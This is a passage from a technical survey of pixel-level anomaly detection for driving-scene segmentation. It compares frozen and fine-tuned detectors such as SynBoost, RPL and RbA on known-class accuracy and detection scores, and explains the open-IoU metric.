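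The table's results are for validation images and come from Yan and Elger, who reran Maskomaly themselves. Their method has the highest AP on Lost and Found, but all three fine-tuned networks raise fewer false alarms when catching 95% of the anomalous pixels, and they do much better on Static. All the anomalies in Lost and Found lie on the road, where the method looks for gaps, whereas Static has objects pasted anywhere in the picture. The comparison with RbA is slightly uneven because Yan and Elger use a larger version of the backbone.

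### Redrawing the street from its labels

Image resynthesis looks for anomalies by generating a realistic street scene from the predicted label map alone and comparing it with the photograph. If the segmentation network has labelled a bird "person", the generator network produces a person there, and a third network detects the mismatch.

The generator trains on Cityscapes images and their label maps. To train the comparison network without any real anomalies, researchers take a correct label map, change the class of a few random objects, and use the generator to produce an image from the altered map. The comparison network then learns to detect where this image differs from the original photograph. None of this training changes the segmentation network, so its output stays exactly the same.

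Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* that this comparison is unreliable when the segmentation network splits an unfamiliar object into several classes, such as a dog labelled part person, part vegetation and part terrain. The generator can't draw anything sensible from such a patchwork, but the softmax probabilities tend to be uncertain there. When the network is confidently wrong, as with the bird, the probabilities don't help, but the redrawing works well.

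SynBoost, their detector, therefore gives the comparison network three extra maps. The first is softmax entropy. The second is the softmax distance, $D = 1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities. The distance is 0.15 for probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and 0.95 for probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. The third measures how much the photograph and the drawing differ in the features of a separate image-recognition network, so that a red car drawn in blue doesn't count as a large difference. The final score is a weighted average of the three maps and the comparison network's output.

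Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training data. Besides the swapped labels, they used Cityscapes void regions as examples of anomalies, and they acknowledge that the method thereby gives up its independence from outlier data. They measured how much each part contributes by training with five random starts and testing on Fishyscapes validation images:

| Version | Lost and Found AP | Static AP |
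|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison network, swapped labels only | 15 ± 5 | 14 ± 4 |
| With void regions in training | 39 ± 9 | 38 ± 8 |
| With the uncertainty maps as well | 58 ± 9 | 57 ± 6 |
| With the final weighted average as well | 55 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 |

Training on void pixels raised AP by about 24 points on both sets, more than any other change. The void classifier on Fishyscapes also trained on void pixels and lost 9.9 points of mIoU, while SynBoost used them in a separate network and lost no mIoU. A detector is therefore "post-hoc" if its training happens outside the segmentation network, regardless of what data it was trained on.

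The weighted average helped mainly by reducing false alarms, cutting FPR95 on Lost and Found from 66 to 40. Di Biase and colleagues chose its weights by trying different combinations. When they learned the weights during training instead, FPR95 rose to 59, which they attributed to the comparison network's overconfidence.

They then sorted the detectors on Fishyscapes by whether the segmentation network needs retraining, and added each network's mIoU. Bayesian and Dirichlet DeepLab fell into the retrained group, along with the outlier head. These are the test results that matter most for the comparison:

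| Detector | Network | mIoU | Lost and Found AP / FPR95 | Static AP / FPR95 | Web, October 2020 AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis, rebuilt | Unchanged | 83.5 | 5.7 / 48.1 | 29.6 / 27.1 | 12.5 / 51.3 |
| SynBoost | Unchanged | 83.5 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 72.6 / 18.8 | 61.3 / 18.9 |
| Outlier head | Retrained | 77.3 | 30.9 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 10.3 | 64.0 / 18.8 |

SynBoost detected anomalies clearly better than the outlier head in real photographs, but the outlier head was better on pasted objects. Di Biase and colleagues conclude that SynBoost refutes the idea of a trade-off between segmentation and anomaly detection. It does refute the claim that good detection always lowers known-class accuracy. But the 6.2-point mIoU gap between SynBoost and the outlier head doesn't measure how much retraining lowers accuracy, because the two detectors started from different networks. SynBoost's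 83.5% mIoU is also 3.2 points above that of the DeepLabv3+ baseline in Fishyscapes, because SynBoost uses a stronger segmentation network.

### A side branch on a frozen network

SynBoost works from the finished label map, so much of what the segmentation network computed along the way is lost to it. Residual pattern learning (RPL), the method of Liu and colleagues, instead attaches a new block to the inside of a frozen DeepLabv3+. Let $h$ be the features from the backbone, $a(h)$ the features after the next frozen block, and $g$ the final classifier. The new block $r$ adds a correction before the classifier:

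$$z = g\big(a(h)\big), \qquad \hat z = g\big(a(h) + r(h)\big)$$

The network produces two sets of logits, $z$ and $\hat z$. The anomaly score is the energy of $\hat z$, and the labels come from $z$. Since $z$ is computed without the new block, the label map is bit-for-bit identical to the original. Labels taken from $\hat z$ could differ, because the correction can move a pixel from one class to another.

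The block has 30.9 million weights and trains on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects. On known pixels, it learns to reproduce the frozen network's own labels and entropy, mistakes included. On pasted objects, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\,-E)$$

where $E$ is the energy of $\hat z$. The loss pushes the logits down until the energy reaches zero, which for 19 equal logits means that each is at −2.94 or lower, and then stops. A further loss uses whole COCO photographs as well as street scenes. It pulls the features of anomalous pixels together, does the same for ordinary pixels, and keeps the two groups apart in both settings.

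This is outlier training, except that its gradients never reach the original weights. Any harm it would otherwise do to known-class accuracy must therefore appear elsewhere, and false alarms are an obvious candidate. Liu and colleagues left out the additional COCO-photograph loss, varied the weight of the outlier loss, and counted the pixels with positive energy in ordinary Cityscapes validation images, which contain about 1.8 million scored pixels each.

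| Weight of the outlier loss | False alarms per image | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,361 | 0.24% |
| 0.10 | 10,785 | 0.60% |
| 0.15 | 19,837 | 1.10% |

Closed-set mIoU is the same in all three rows, but tripling the weight multiplied the false alarms by 4.5. At a weight of 0.05, the loss on whole COCO photographs reduced them to 1,949 pixels.

### Frozen and fine-tuned detectors on the same test sets

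Liu and colleagues collected results from the official Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets, whose labels are not public. Each cell gives AP and FPR95.

| Detector | Outlier data | Static | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged network** | | | | | |
| Nearest-neighbour density | None | 44.0 / 20.3 | 3.6 / 30.0 | 37.5 / 70.8 | 0.8 / 46.4 |
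| Image resynthesis | None | 29.6 / 27.1 | 5.7 / 48.1 | 52.3 / 25.9 | 37.7 / 4.7 |
| SynBoost | Void regions | 72.6 / 18.8 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 56.4 / 61.9 | 71.3 / 3.2 |
| RPL | COCO | 96.0 / 0.5 | 54.0 / 2.3 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 |
| **Fine-tuned network** | | | | | |
| Entropy maximisation | COCO | 86.6 / 8.6 | 30.0 / 35.1 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| PEBAL | COCO | 92.4 / 1.7 | 44.2 / 7.6 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
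| DenseHybrid | Pasted objects | 72.3 / 5.5 | 43.9 / 6.2 | 42.1 / 62.3 | 80.8 / 6.0 |

RPL beats all three fine-tuned networks on every measure except AP on RoadAnomaly21, where entropy maximisation scores two points higher. Among the unchanged networks, the detectors with more outlier data do better. The methods also differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits SynBoost's experiment with void regions. Outlier data seems to separate the strong detectors from the weak ones, and a frozen network can benefit from it too.

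Fine-tuning the networks for anomaly detection reduced their known-class accuracy. On the Cityscapes test set, Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 1.27 points for PEBAL and 0.95 for entropy maximisation, and none for SynBoost or RPL. PEBAL's loss is larger than the 0.2 to 0.7 points that its developers reported on validation images, some of which PEBAL's network had probably seen in training.

StreetHazards allows a closer comparison because RPL and DenseHybrid started from the same trained network there. RPL avoided DenseHybrid's two-point loss of closed-set mIoU and detected anomalies no worse, with an AP of 31.2 and an FPR95 of 8.2, compared with 30.2 and 13.0 for DenseHybrid.

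One might suspect that RPL's lead comes from its better losses, and that freezing the network is a handicap which those losses overcome. Liu and colleagues also trained their side branch with the losses of the fine-tuning methods, which gives some idea. These are validation results, again as AP and FPR95:

| Outlier loss | Where it acts | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
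| Entropy | Fine-tuned network | 41.3 / 37.7 | 80.1 / 17.4 | 94.1 / 0.4 |
| Entropy | Side branch | 52.1 / 5.0 | 60.8 / 27.6 | 80.9 / 2.5 |
| Energy with margins | Fine-tuned network (PEBAL) | 58.8 / 4.8 | 53.1 / 36.7 | 10.5 / 7.9 |
| Energy with margins | Side branch | 51.5 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 28.2 | 71.4 / 1.6 |

The side branch does better on Lost and Found and worse on the other two sets with the entropy loss, and the reverse is true with the energy loss. These results show no consistent disadvantage to freezing the network, though the comparisons are inexact because PEBAL also has an abstention class and the entropy method trained on whole photographs.

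Liu and colleagues also attached RPL to networks already fine-tuned with PEBAL or entropy maximisation, and detection improved in both cases. The side branch leaves those networks' labels exactly as they were, so it does not recover any accuracy lost in the earlier fine-tuning.

### Adapters that keep only the backbone fixed

Some recent detectors freeze much of the network but do not preserve its predictions. In *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes*, Rai, Mancini and colleagues (2025) add a trainable adapter to a frozen vision transformer backbone. The adapter processes the image in two streams, one for known classes and one for anomalies. A Mask2Former decoder turns the first stream into labels, and a small layer turns the second into an anomaly map.

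The decoder trains along with the adapter, and the frozen backbone cannot label a street by itself, so there is no original label map to go back to. The two streams also share their first convolutional layers, so the outlier loss on the anomaly stream can affect features that the known classes use. Closed-set mIoU on Cityscapes was 84.93% without outlier supervision and 84.62% with it. This 0.31-point drop may well be chance, since Rai and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, but a strictly post-hoc detector would cause no drop.

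The 84.62% is still higher than the 82.25% listed for RbA. But the adapter network was already ahead before outlier training, so the gap is weak evidence of which method better preserves known-class accuracy. On five detection sets, the adapter network averages an AP of 84.2 and an FPR95 of 6.8, compared with 79.3 and 7.7 for Mask2Anomaly and 77.6 and 8.6 for RbA.

Rai and colleagues tested freezing more directly in a smaller version of the experiment. They kept the same small backbone, decoder and outlier loss, and either fine-tuned everything or froze the backbone and trained the adapter. Average AP was 54.4 with full fine-tuning and 68.9 with the adapter. They argue that fine-tuning distorts what the backbone learned from its much larger original dataset. The adapter's two streams surely help too, since an ordinary adapter without them reached only 60.6.

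It is less clear what outlier data the method uses. Rai and colleagues write that they use only void regions and artificial patches that a generative model produces from random noise. But that model was trained on objects from Pascal VOC and COCO, and they mark the method in their results table as using real outliers.

It is also unclear whether VL-Anomaly, from He and colleagues, changes the labels. It builds on Mask2Anomaly and adds a module that matches image features with CLIP's representations of the class names. He and colleagues train this module with COCO outliers while keeping the segmentation network frozen. But the module also refines the queries that Mask2Former uses to classify regions, so the labels could change if they come from the refined queries instead of the original ones. He and colleagues report no mIoU that would show whether they do.

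On the Lost and Found validation images, VL-Anomaly raised AP from 46.0 to 69.5 compared with He and colleagues' rerun of Mask2Anomaly, but FPR95 worsened from 4.4 to 8.4. On RoadAnomaly21, AP rose from 88.7 to 95.1 and FPR95 fell from 14.6 to 3.5. The final score is a weighted sum, and He and colleagues say they adjusted the weights by hand on several datasets, which may inflate the results somewhat.

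### Time, memory and unfamiliar streets

Computing a score from existing logits takes almost no time, but added networks can be slow. Blum and colleagues found on Fishyscapes that extra processing can make inference up to about 100 times slower. Di Biase and colleagues timed each part of SynBoost on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, along with a light version that uses smaller networks to segment and redraw the image.

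| Step | SynBoost, milliseconds | Light version, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1,256 | 47 |
| Redrawing the image | 192 | 62 |
| Feature differences | 13 | 13 |
| Comparison network | 53 | 53 |
| Total | 1,514 | 175 |

The full version takes 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres, so it is too slow for driving on this hardware. Segmentation takes up most of that time, and the detector adds only 21% to it. In the light version, the detector takes nearly three times as long as the segmentation. A detector with a fixed running time takes up a larger share of the total time when the segmentation network is faster.

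A detector can still reduce known-class accuracy by taking computing time from segmentation. The light version's segmentation network has an mIoU of 70.6%, 12.9 points below the full version's. If a vehicle has 175 milliseconds per image, SynBoost uses 128 of them. Without a detector, the vehicle could use all 175 for segmentation and would presumably run a better network. Comparing closed-set mIoU before and after adding the detector would not show this loss, because the smaller network is chosen before either measurement.

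Detectors that share the segmentation network's features should need less computation. RPL reuses the backbone and adds only a block and a second pass through the final classifier. Its 30.9 million weights take up about 124 megabytes at four bytes each. VL-Anomaly slows Mask2Anomaly from 8.3 to 6.7 images per second, about 29 milliseconds more per image. Most of the slowdown comes from running CLIP on the whole image, which improved FPR95 by 0.8 points and left AP practically unchanged. Yan and Elger call their road-aware method lightweight but give no running times, and the number of crops it runs CLIP on varies with the scene.

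Memory limits can also reduce detection quality. Di Biase and colleagues ran SynBoost's comparison network at a quarter of the image's width and height to fit the method on the graphics card and speed it up. An object 12 pixels wide shrinks to three, and the failures they show include some with small objects.

Detectors that leave the segmentation network unchanged preserve its known-class accuracy, but they can still produce many more false positives on unfamiliar streets. SynBoost's FPR95 is 15.8 on Lost and Found and 61.9 on RoadAnomaly21, whose photographs look much less like Cityscapes. When the segmentation network mislabels ordinary parts of a scene, the redrawn image differs from the photograph there too, so the comparison network can mistake those parts for anomalies. Fine-tuning the segmentation network doesn't reliably prevent this decline. Between the same two datasets, FPR95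 rises from 7.6 to 40.8 for PEBAL and from 6.2 to 62.3 for DenseHybrid.

Training on more varied images improves anomaly detection. RPL applies a loss to whole COCO photographs, which trains the detector on ordinary and anomalous objects outside city streets. This loss lowered FPR95 from 25.7 to 7.2 on the RoadAnomaly21 validation images. That set has only ten images, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but FPR95 also fell on the 60 photographs of Road Anomaly, from 30.7 to 17.7.

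## Whether better segmentation networks detect anomalies better

Altering a network for anomaly detection can lower its mIoU, but that does not establish whether networks with a high mIoU are better or worse detectors to begin with. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with entropy maximisation, DeepLabv3+ had both a higher mIoU and a higher AP on Lost and Found than DualGCNNet before outlier training. Outlier training then raised AP and lowered mIoU in each network. Comparing different networks can therefore give the opposite result from comparing one network before and after training.

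Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, especially since DeepLabv3+ was probably trained on some of the validation images. Most larger comparisons either cover a different task or report only one of the two scores.

### Accuracy and unseen classes in image classification

The best-known evidence that models with higher known-class accuracy also detect anomalies better comes from classifying whole images. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether they could recognise images of the remaining classes as unfamiliar. Across three training methods and the standard small datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unseen ones.

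That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet's 200 classes are hard in both respects. Some of the correlation therefore probably reflects differences between the datasets rather than between the classifiers.

A larger experiment avoids this problem by keeping the 1,000 known classes of ImageNet fixed and comparing different architectures. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 when the unseen classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. A linear relationship with accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC in the first case and 40% in the second. Among ResNets, a single family of architectures, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. Accuracy therefore predicts detection very well among networks of similar design, and less well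 among dissimilar ones.

One vision transformer did not follow the trend. Its pretraining data included categories from the supposedly unseen classes, which gave it an advantage in detection that was largely unrelated to its accuracy.

Vaze and colleagues also improved a classifier's training with a longer schedule, more varied image distortions and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, AUROC rose from a previously published 57.7 to 82.7, both scored by the highest softmax probability. A specialised open-set method had reached 78.2. When they gave that method similar training improvements, its average across the benchmarks was within 0.03 points of that of a plain classifier scored by its maximum logit. Some of the apparent progress in detection may therefore have come from better classifiers. This is hard to check because, as they point out, papers often omit accuracy on the known classes.

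They explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of its predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier. A more accurate classifier should therefore be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better warning sign.

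The last step of this argument is the weakest. Calibration on known classes does not constrain the network's confidence on anything else. A classifier of cats and dogs could be perfectly calibrated on images of cats and dogs and still label every horse a dog with full confidence.

### More street images and stronger backbones

In road scenes, the closest equivalent is an experiment with RbA, which flags pixels that don't fit any known class. *Supplementary Material for “RbA”* describes training the network on Mapillary street images as well as Cityscapes, after converting the Mapillary labels to the Cityscapes classes. Its table compares the results with those of the network trained only on Cityscapes.

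| Backbone and training data | RoadAnomaly21 AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Cityscapes | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 |
| Swin-B, Cityscapes, then outlier training | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| Swin-B, Cityscapes and Mapillary | 94.5 / 4.6 | 93.7 / 0.15 |
| Swin-L, Cityscapes and Mapillary | 93.8 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.08 |

The supplement does not specify whether the networks trained on Mapillary also had outlier training. Even if they did, the extra street images raised AP by 3.6 points on RoadAnomaly21 and cut FPR95 by more than half. The larger Swin-L backbone helped on only one of the two test sets.

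Nayal and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that RbA works better when the network segments known classes better. That is plausible, but they give no mIoU for the networks trained on Mapillary. The extra images may have helped mainly by making unfamiliar streets look less unusual. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 differ a lot from Cityscapes, so a network could raise far fewer false alarms on them even if its Cityscapes mIoU did not improve.

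They also trained Mask2Former with five backbones, keeping the other settings the same. Each cell gives AP before and after outlier training.

| Backbone | Road Anomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 21.6 → 52.0 | 24.8 → 44.6 |
| ResNet101 | 38.1 → 61.9 | 30.1 → 47.1 |
| MViT | 57.2 → 73.1 | 47.8 → 63.7 |
| Mix Transformer | 65.7 → 78.1 | 40.3 → 51.3 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 → 85.4 | 61.0 → 70.8 |

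The choice of backbone mattered more than outlier training. On Road Anomaly, replacing ResNet101 with Swin-B raised AP by 40 points without any outlier data, whereas outlier training raised it by 24 points for ResNet101 and 7 for Swin-B. Swin-B without outlier training also beat every other backbone with outlier training on that dataset, though it beat the Mix Transformer only narrowly.

The table again lacks mIoU, so it shows that some backbones are better for detection but not whether they also segment better. The two convolutional backbones give some reason to doubt that better segmenters are better detectors. In the DeepLabv3+ weights that Tian and colleagues used, WideResNet38 had a higher mIoU than ResNet101, but in Mask2Former it detected anomalies worse than ResNet101 on both test sets. This would be a counterexample if WideResNet38 also has the higher mIoU in Mask2Former.

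### More decoder layers

The original Mask2Former has nine transformer decoder layers. For RbA, Nayal and colleagues kept only one because they found that deeper decoders segmented known classes better but detected anomalies worse.

The RbA supplement compares one, four, seven and nine layers. Adding layers raised mIoU on Cityscapes but worsened AP and FPR95 on Road Anomaly. The supplement plots these results on a scale from 0 to 1 without giving values, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. It lists the experiment among the architecture choices, separately from the tests of outlier training, so the trade-off apparently arises in ordinary training without outlier data.

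To find the cause, Nayal and colleagues split the network's error on the Cityscapes validation images into two parts. The mask losses, which measure how much the predicted regions differ from the correct ones, fell as they added layers. The classification loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct class less probability, rose. They conclude that a deeper decoder raises mIoU by drawing better masks but increases confusion about what the regions contain. Anomaly detection gets worse because it depends more on the class scores than on precise outlines.

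Confident mistakes are one way mIoU can rise while the classification loss gets worse. Suppose a network classifies nine of ten regions correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.7 each time, and gives the right class 0.2 in the region it gets wrong. Its average loss is 0.48. A second network that gives the right class 0.99 in the nine regions and 0.001 in the tenth makes the same number of errors, but its average loss is 0.70. With slightly better masks, it would also have the higher mIoU. A network that is this confident when wrong is also likely to classify an anomaly, such as a mattress, with high confidence.

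Decoder depth may also matter for a reason specific to RbA, whose score relies on each class having one query that can work alone. When Nayal and colleagues silenced the other queries, deeper decoders had a lower mIoU. Queries exchange information in every decoder layer, so those in a deeper decoder presumably depend more on one another. A detector that did not need independent queries might lose less from the extra layers, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with other anomaly scores.

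AP rose on both Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes Lost and Found as the number of queries increased towards 100, so not every addition to the network hurt detection. The conflict therefore comes from how the decoder uses its capacity, and does not show that smaller networks are generally better detectors.

### Confidence in bad weather and on foreign streets

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, compared many networks trained on Cityscapes and found that those with a higher mIoU were worse at "out-of-domain detection". The best network at this task used ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet in the comparison. At first sight, this contradicts the results from image classification.

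However, the main comparison tested whether the network's average confidence over each image could distinguish Cityscapes images from images of Indian streets or of fog, rain, snow and night. It did not involve unknown objects. A network that still recognises the road in fog should remain confident there, which makes its confidence less useful for telling foggy images from clear ones. For a detector of road anomalies, this confidence is an advantage because it means fewer false alarms in fog.

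More worryingly, de Jorge and colleagues found that from Cityscapes to the bad-weather images, the segmentation error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled for recent networks and tripled for those based on ResNets. The calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. They also found no clear relationship between mIoU and calibration error across networks, which undermines the argument that better segmenters should be better detectors because they are better calibrated.

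*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar conflict in a comparison of two models trained with labels for an eighth of the Cityscapes training images. UniMatchV2 kept a higher mIoU than the other, an ordinary supervised model, as the images became more distorted, but it was uncertain about a smaller share of the pixels it got wrong. In a foggy scene where both models misclassified a bus, the supervised model was more uncertain about it. These errors are on known classes, so they are only indirect evidence about anomalies, but they show that a network can classify pixels more accurately without getting better at flagging its mistakes.

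Cityscapes mIoU is also an incomplete measure of a segmentation network's quality. In de Jorge and colleagues' results, a transformer network called Segmenter and a network with a ResNet-50 backbone both scored about 76% on Cityscapes, but on the bad-weather images Segmenter scored 63% and the ResNet-50 network 47%. The two would look equally good on Cityscapes alone, even though the ResNet-50 network would probably mistake far more ordinary road for something else in the rain.

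### Why mIoU cannot determine detection

Adding the same amount to every logit at a pixel changes its maximum-logit score but not its label. If a network produces high logits on unfamiliar objects, a detector using this score will miss them, regardless of the network's mIoU. The shift doesn't affect softmax scores, but dividing the logits at each pixel by a positive number, called a temperature, changes those scores without changing the labels. De Jorge and colleagues trained a small network to choose the temperature for each pixel, and out-of-domain detection improved somewhat.

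Two networks can therefore have identical mIoU and very different detection scores. Any correlation between mIoU and detection scores must come from how people build and train networks in practice. The most likely common cause is feature quality. A backbone that represents dogs and pedestrians differently makes it easier both to label the pedestrian correctly and to detect that the dog belongs to none of the known classes. More varied training data helps for similar reasons.

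Once the features are fixed, the remaining choices can favour one task over the other. Extra decoder layers improve masks but worsen class scores, and some outlier losses improve the anomaly score but make the predicted labels less accurate. A better backbone can more than make up for this drop in accuracy, so a network altered for anomaly detection may still have a higher mIoU than an older, unaltered network.

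### Comparing results across papers

Recent detectors often combine a new backbone, different pretraining and a new method, so it is hard to tell which change improved the results. The dual-stream adapter of Rai and colleagues (2025), one of the few cases with scores for both tasks, had a higher mIoU and a higher average AP than RbA, so one system can do better at both tasks than an earlier one. The comparison does not show that the higher mIoU caused the better detection, because the backbone, its pretraining and the outlier data also changed.

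Which backbone works better can depend on image resolution. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) compares versions of an anomaly detector built on DINOv2 and DINOv3, two networks pretrained on large image collections. The anomalies in this test were small stickers.

| Backbone | AP at 1,792 pixels | AP at 896 pixels | AP at 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 39.5 |
| DINOv3 | 56.8 | 24.9 | 10.6 |

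DINOv3 is 13 points ahead at the highest resolution and 29 points behind at the lowest. The study attributes this decline to DINOv3's larger patches (the squares into which the network divides an image), which leave too little detail for small objects. If two papers each tested one backbone at a different resolution, a comparison of their results could favor either backbone.

Which pixels are counted can affect the scores even more. In another test in the same study, DINOv2 had an AP of 87.5 and DINOv3 had 78.9 when only the road region counted, but both fell below 1 when the full frame counted.

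Copied results add further errors. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists an AP of 90.28 for RbA on Road Anomaly, but Nayal and colleagues' own paper reports 85.42. The difference of almost five points is larger than many claimed improvements.

He and colleagues report Fishyscapes validation results, but the PEBAL scores in their table match those from the official test sets. On Lost and Found, their detector leads PEBAL by 25 points of AP in the table, but by only 11 if one uses PEBAL's validation score of 58.8. SynBoost's results for Static and Lost and Found also appear to be swapped in the table.

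A fairer test would compare several backbones at the same resolution, with the same training data and anomaly score, and report mIoU and anomaly detection performance for the same weights. Nayal and colleagues' comparison of five backbones meets most of these conditions. Adding each network's mIoU, on Cityscapes and on less familiar streets, would show whether the networks that segment better also detect anomalies better.

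## What happens to known classes when flagged pixels are relabelled

When a vehicle's detector flags pixels, the simplest response is to replace their labels with "anomaly", which raises the number of possible labels from 19 to 20. This corrects a mattress that was labelled "road", but it also mislabels any real road that scores above the threshold. In published results, the resulting loss of known-class accuracy is usually several times larger than the loss from fine-tuning.

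The harm from a false alarm depends on the class. A pedestrian relabelled as an anomaly is still an obstacle, but the planning software loses the information that this is a person who might step off the kerb. Relabelled road can make the car brake unnecessarily. The vehicle could store the old label alongside the alarm, but its software would still have to select which one to act on.

### Open-IoU

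Grcić and colleagues proposed open-IoU in 2022 to score the final map. For one of the $K$ known classes, $k$, it is

$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + \sum_{i \neq k} FP_k^i + \sum_{i \neq k} FN_k^i}$$

Here $FP_k^i$ is the number of pixels of class $i$ that the system labels $k$, and $FN_k^i$ is the number of pixels of class $k$ that it labels $i$. Both sums run over $K+1$ classes, the last of which is "anomaly". Ordinary IoU lacks the two terms for that last class, which count missed anomalies labelled $k$ and pixels of class $k$ that the detector wrongly flags.

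The final score is the average over the $K$ known classes. A perfect detector flags every anomalous pixel and nothing else, so both extra terms are zero and open-IoU equals closed-set mIoU. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the detector's errors. Including the anomaly class in the average would make the scores differ even with a perfect detector. With 19 known classes and a closed-set mIoU of 80%, a score of 100% on the anomaly class would raise the average to 81%.

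In the earlier example, a class has 900 correctly labelled pixels, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, giving an IoU of 0.90. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the 950 pixels predicted as that class, 90 correct pixels become false negatives and 5 false positives are removed. The counts are then 810, 45 and 140, so the class's IoU falls to 810/995, or 0.81, while closed-set mIoU stays the same.

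Suppose the scene also contains 200 anomalous pixels that the network gives the same label, and the detector catches 160 of them. The 40 it misses are additional false positives for that class.

| Final map | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set scoring, anomalies ignored | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 10% of labelled known pixels flagged | 810 | 45 | 140 | 0.81 |
| The same, with 40 missed anomalous pixels | 810 | 85 | 140 | 0.78 |
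| No detector, 200 anomalous pixels mislabelled | 900 | 250 | 50 | 0.75 |

With the detector, the final map scores 12 points below the closed-set mIoU but three points above what it would score without a detector. Closed-set mIoU excludes the labelling errors that anomalies cause, so it is not a realistic baseline for a vehicle that encounters one.

The five false positives that the detector removed belong to other known classes, where they already counted as errors, so relabelling them raises this class's IoU without lowering any other's. If the detector flagged all 50 false positives and nothing else, the class's IoU would rise to 900/950, or about 0.95. False alarms therefore lower IoU only where the network had classified the pixel correctly. Open-IoU could even exceed closed-set mIoU if the detector found the network's mistakes unusually well.

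### Results on StreetHazards

Computing open-IoU requires test images with labels for both the known classes and the anomalies. In 2022 Grcić and colleagues knew of only one suitable dataset, the simulated StreetHazards. They set the threshold to detect 95% of anomalous pixels in one of its two test towns, measured open-IoU in the other, and then swapped the towns. This resembles real use, where the threshold has to be fixed before the vehicle is on the road. The final score is the average of the two results, weighted by the number of images in each town.

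The table shows their results and a later one that Rai and colleagues reported for Mask2Anomaly under the same procedure. The last column shows the drop caused by relabelling, in points.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 7.0 | 28.7 | 65.0 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.5 | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |
| Maximum logit | 11.6 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 |
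| Energy training | 12.9 | 18.2 | 63.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 14.6 | 17.7 | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.9 |
| Separate outlier branch | 19.7 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Outlier branch with softmax | 18.8 | 30.9 | 66.6 | 43.6 | 23.0 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 17.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 58.1 | 14.9 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 12.5 |

DenseHybrid's closed-set mIoU is two points below the ordinary network's 65.0%, and relabelling takes away another 17.2 points. The ordinary network with a maximum-logit detector keeps its closed-set score but loses 23.8 points to relabelling, so DenseHybrid produces the better final map despite its lower closed-set score. Outlier exposure is a more extreme case. It has the lowest closed-set mIoU in the table but a higher open-IoU than any of the three detectors that leave the ordinary network unchanged.

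Those three detectors (ODIN, maximum softmax and maximum logit) produce identical labels before relabelling, but their open-IoU ranges from 28.8% to 41.2%. ODIN slightly perturbs the input image before computing its score. Its AP and FPR95 are almost the same as maximum softmax's, but its open-IoU is six points lower.

A detector with a higher AP can still flag more known pixels. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) combines the output of a separate outlier branch with softmax confidence. The branch alone has a higher AP than the combination, but it has to flag 56.2% of known pixels to catch 95% of anomalous ones, compared with 30.9% for the combination, and its open-IoU is almost ten points lower. The hardest anomalies affect the threshold needed to reach 95% far more than they affect AP.

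FPR95 is a better guide but still not enough on its own, because it counts pixels, while open-IoU averages over classes. Suppose DenseHybrid's false alarms covered 13% of the pixels in every class, whether the network had labelled them correctly or not. A mean of 63% would then fall to about 56%, but Grcić and colleagues measured 45.8%. Missed anomalies and the use of a threshold set in another town may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because false alarms are more common in small or rare classes, where a few pixels can greatly reduce the IoU.

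Mask2Anomaly's smaller loss is harder to interpret because its network has a stronger backbone, the Swin-B transformer, and its relabelling rule may be different. Rai and colleagues add the thresholded anomaly score to the list of class scores and pick the largest, but the published formula leaves unclear whether thresholding turns the score of every flagged pixel into 1 or keeps the original score. If the score becomes 1, this is the same as overriding the label. If the original score is kept, a flagged pixel with a class score of 0.6 and an anomaly score of 0.4 keeps its class, and the final map labels fewer than 95% of the anomalous pixels as anomalous.

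### ISSU, a test on Indian roads

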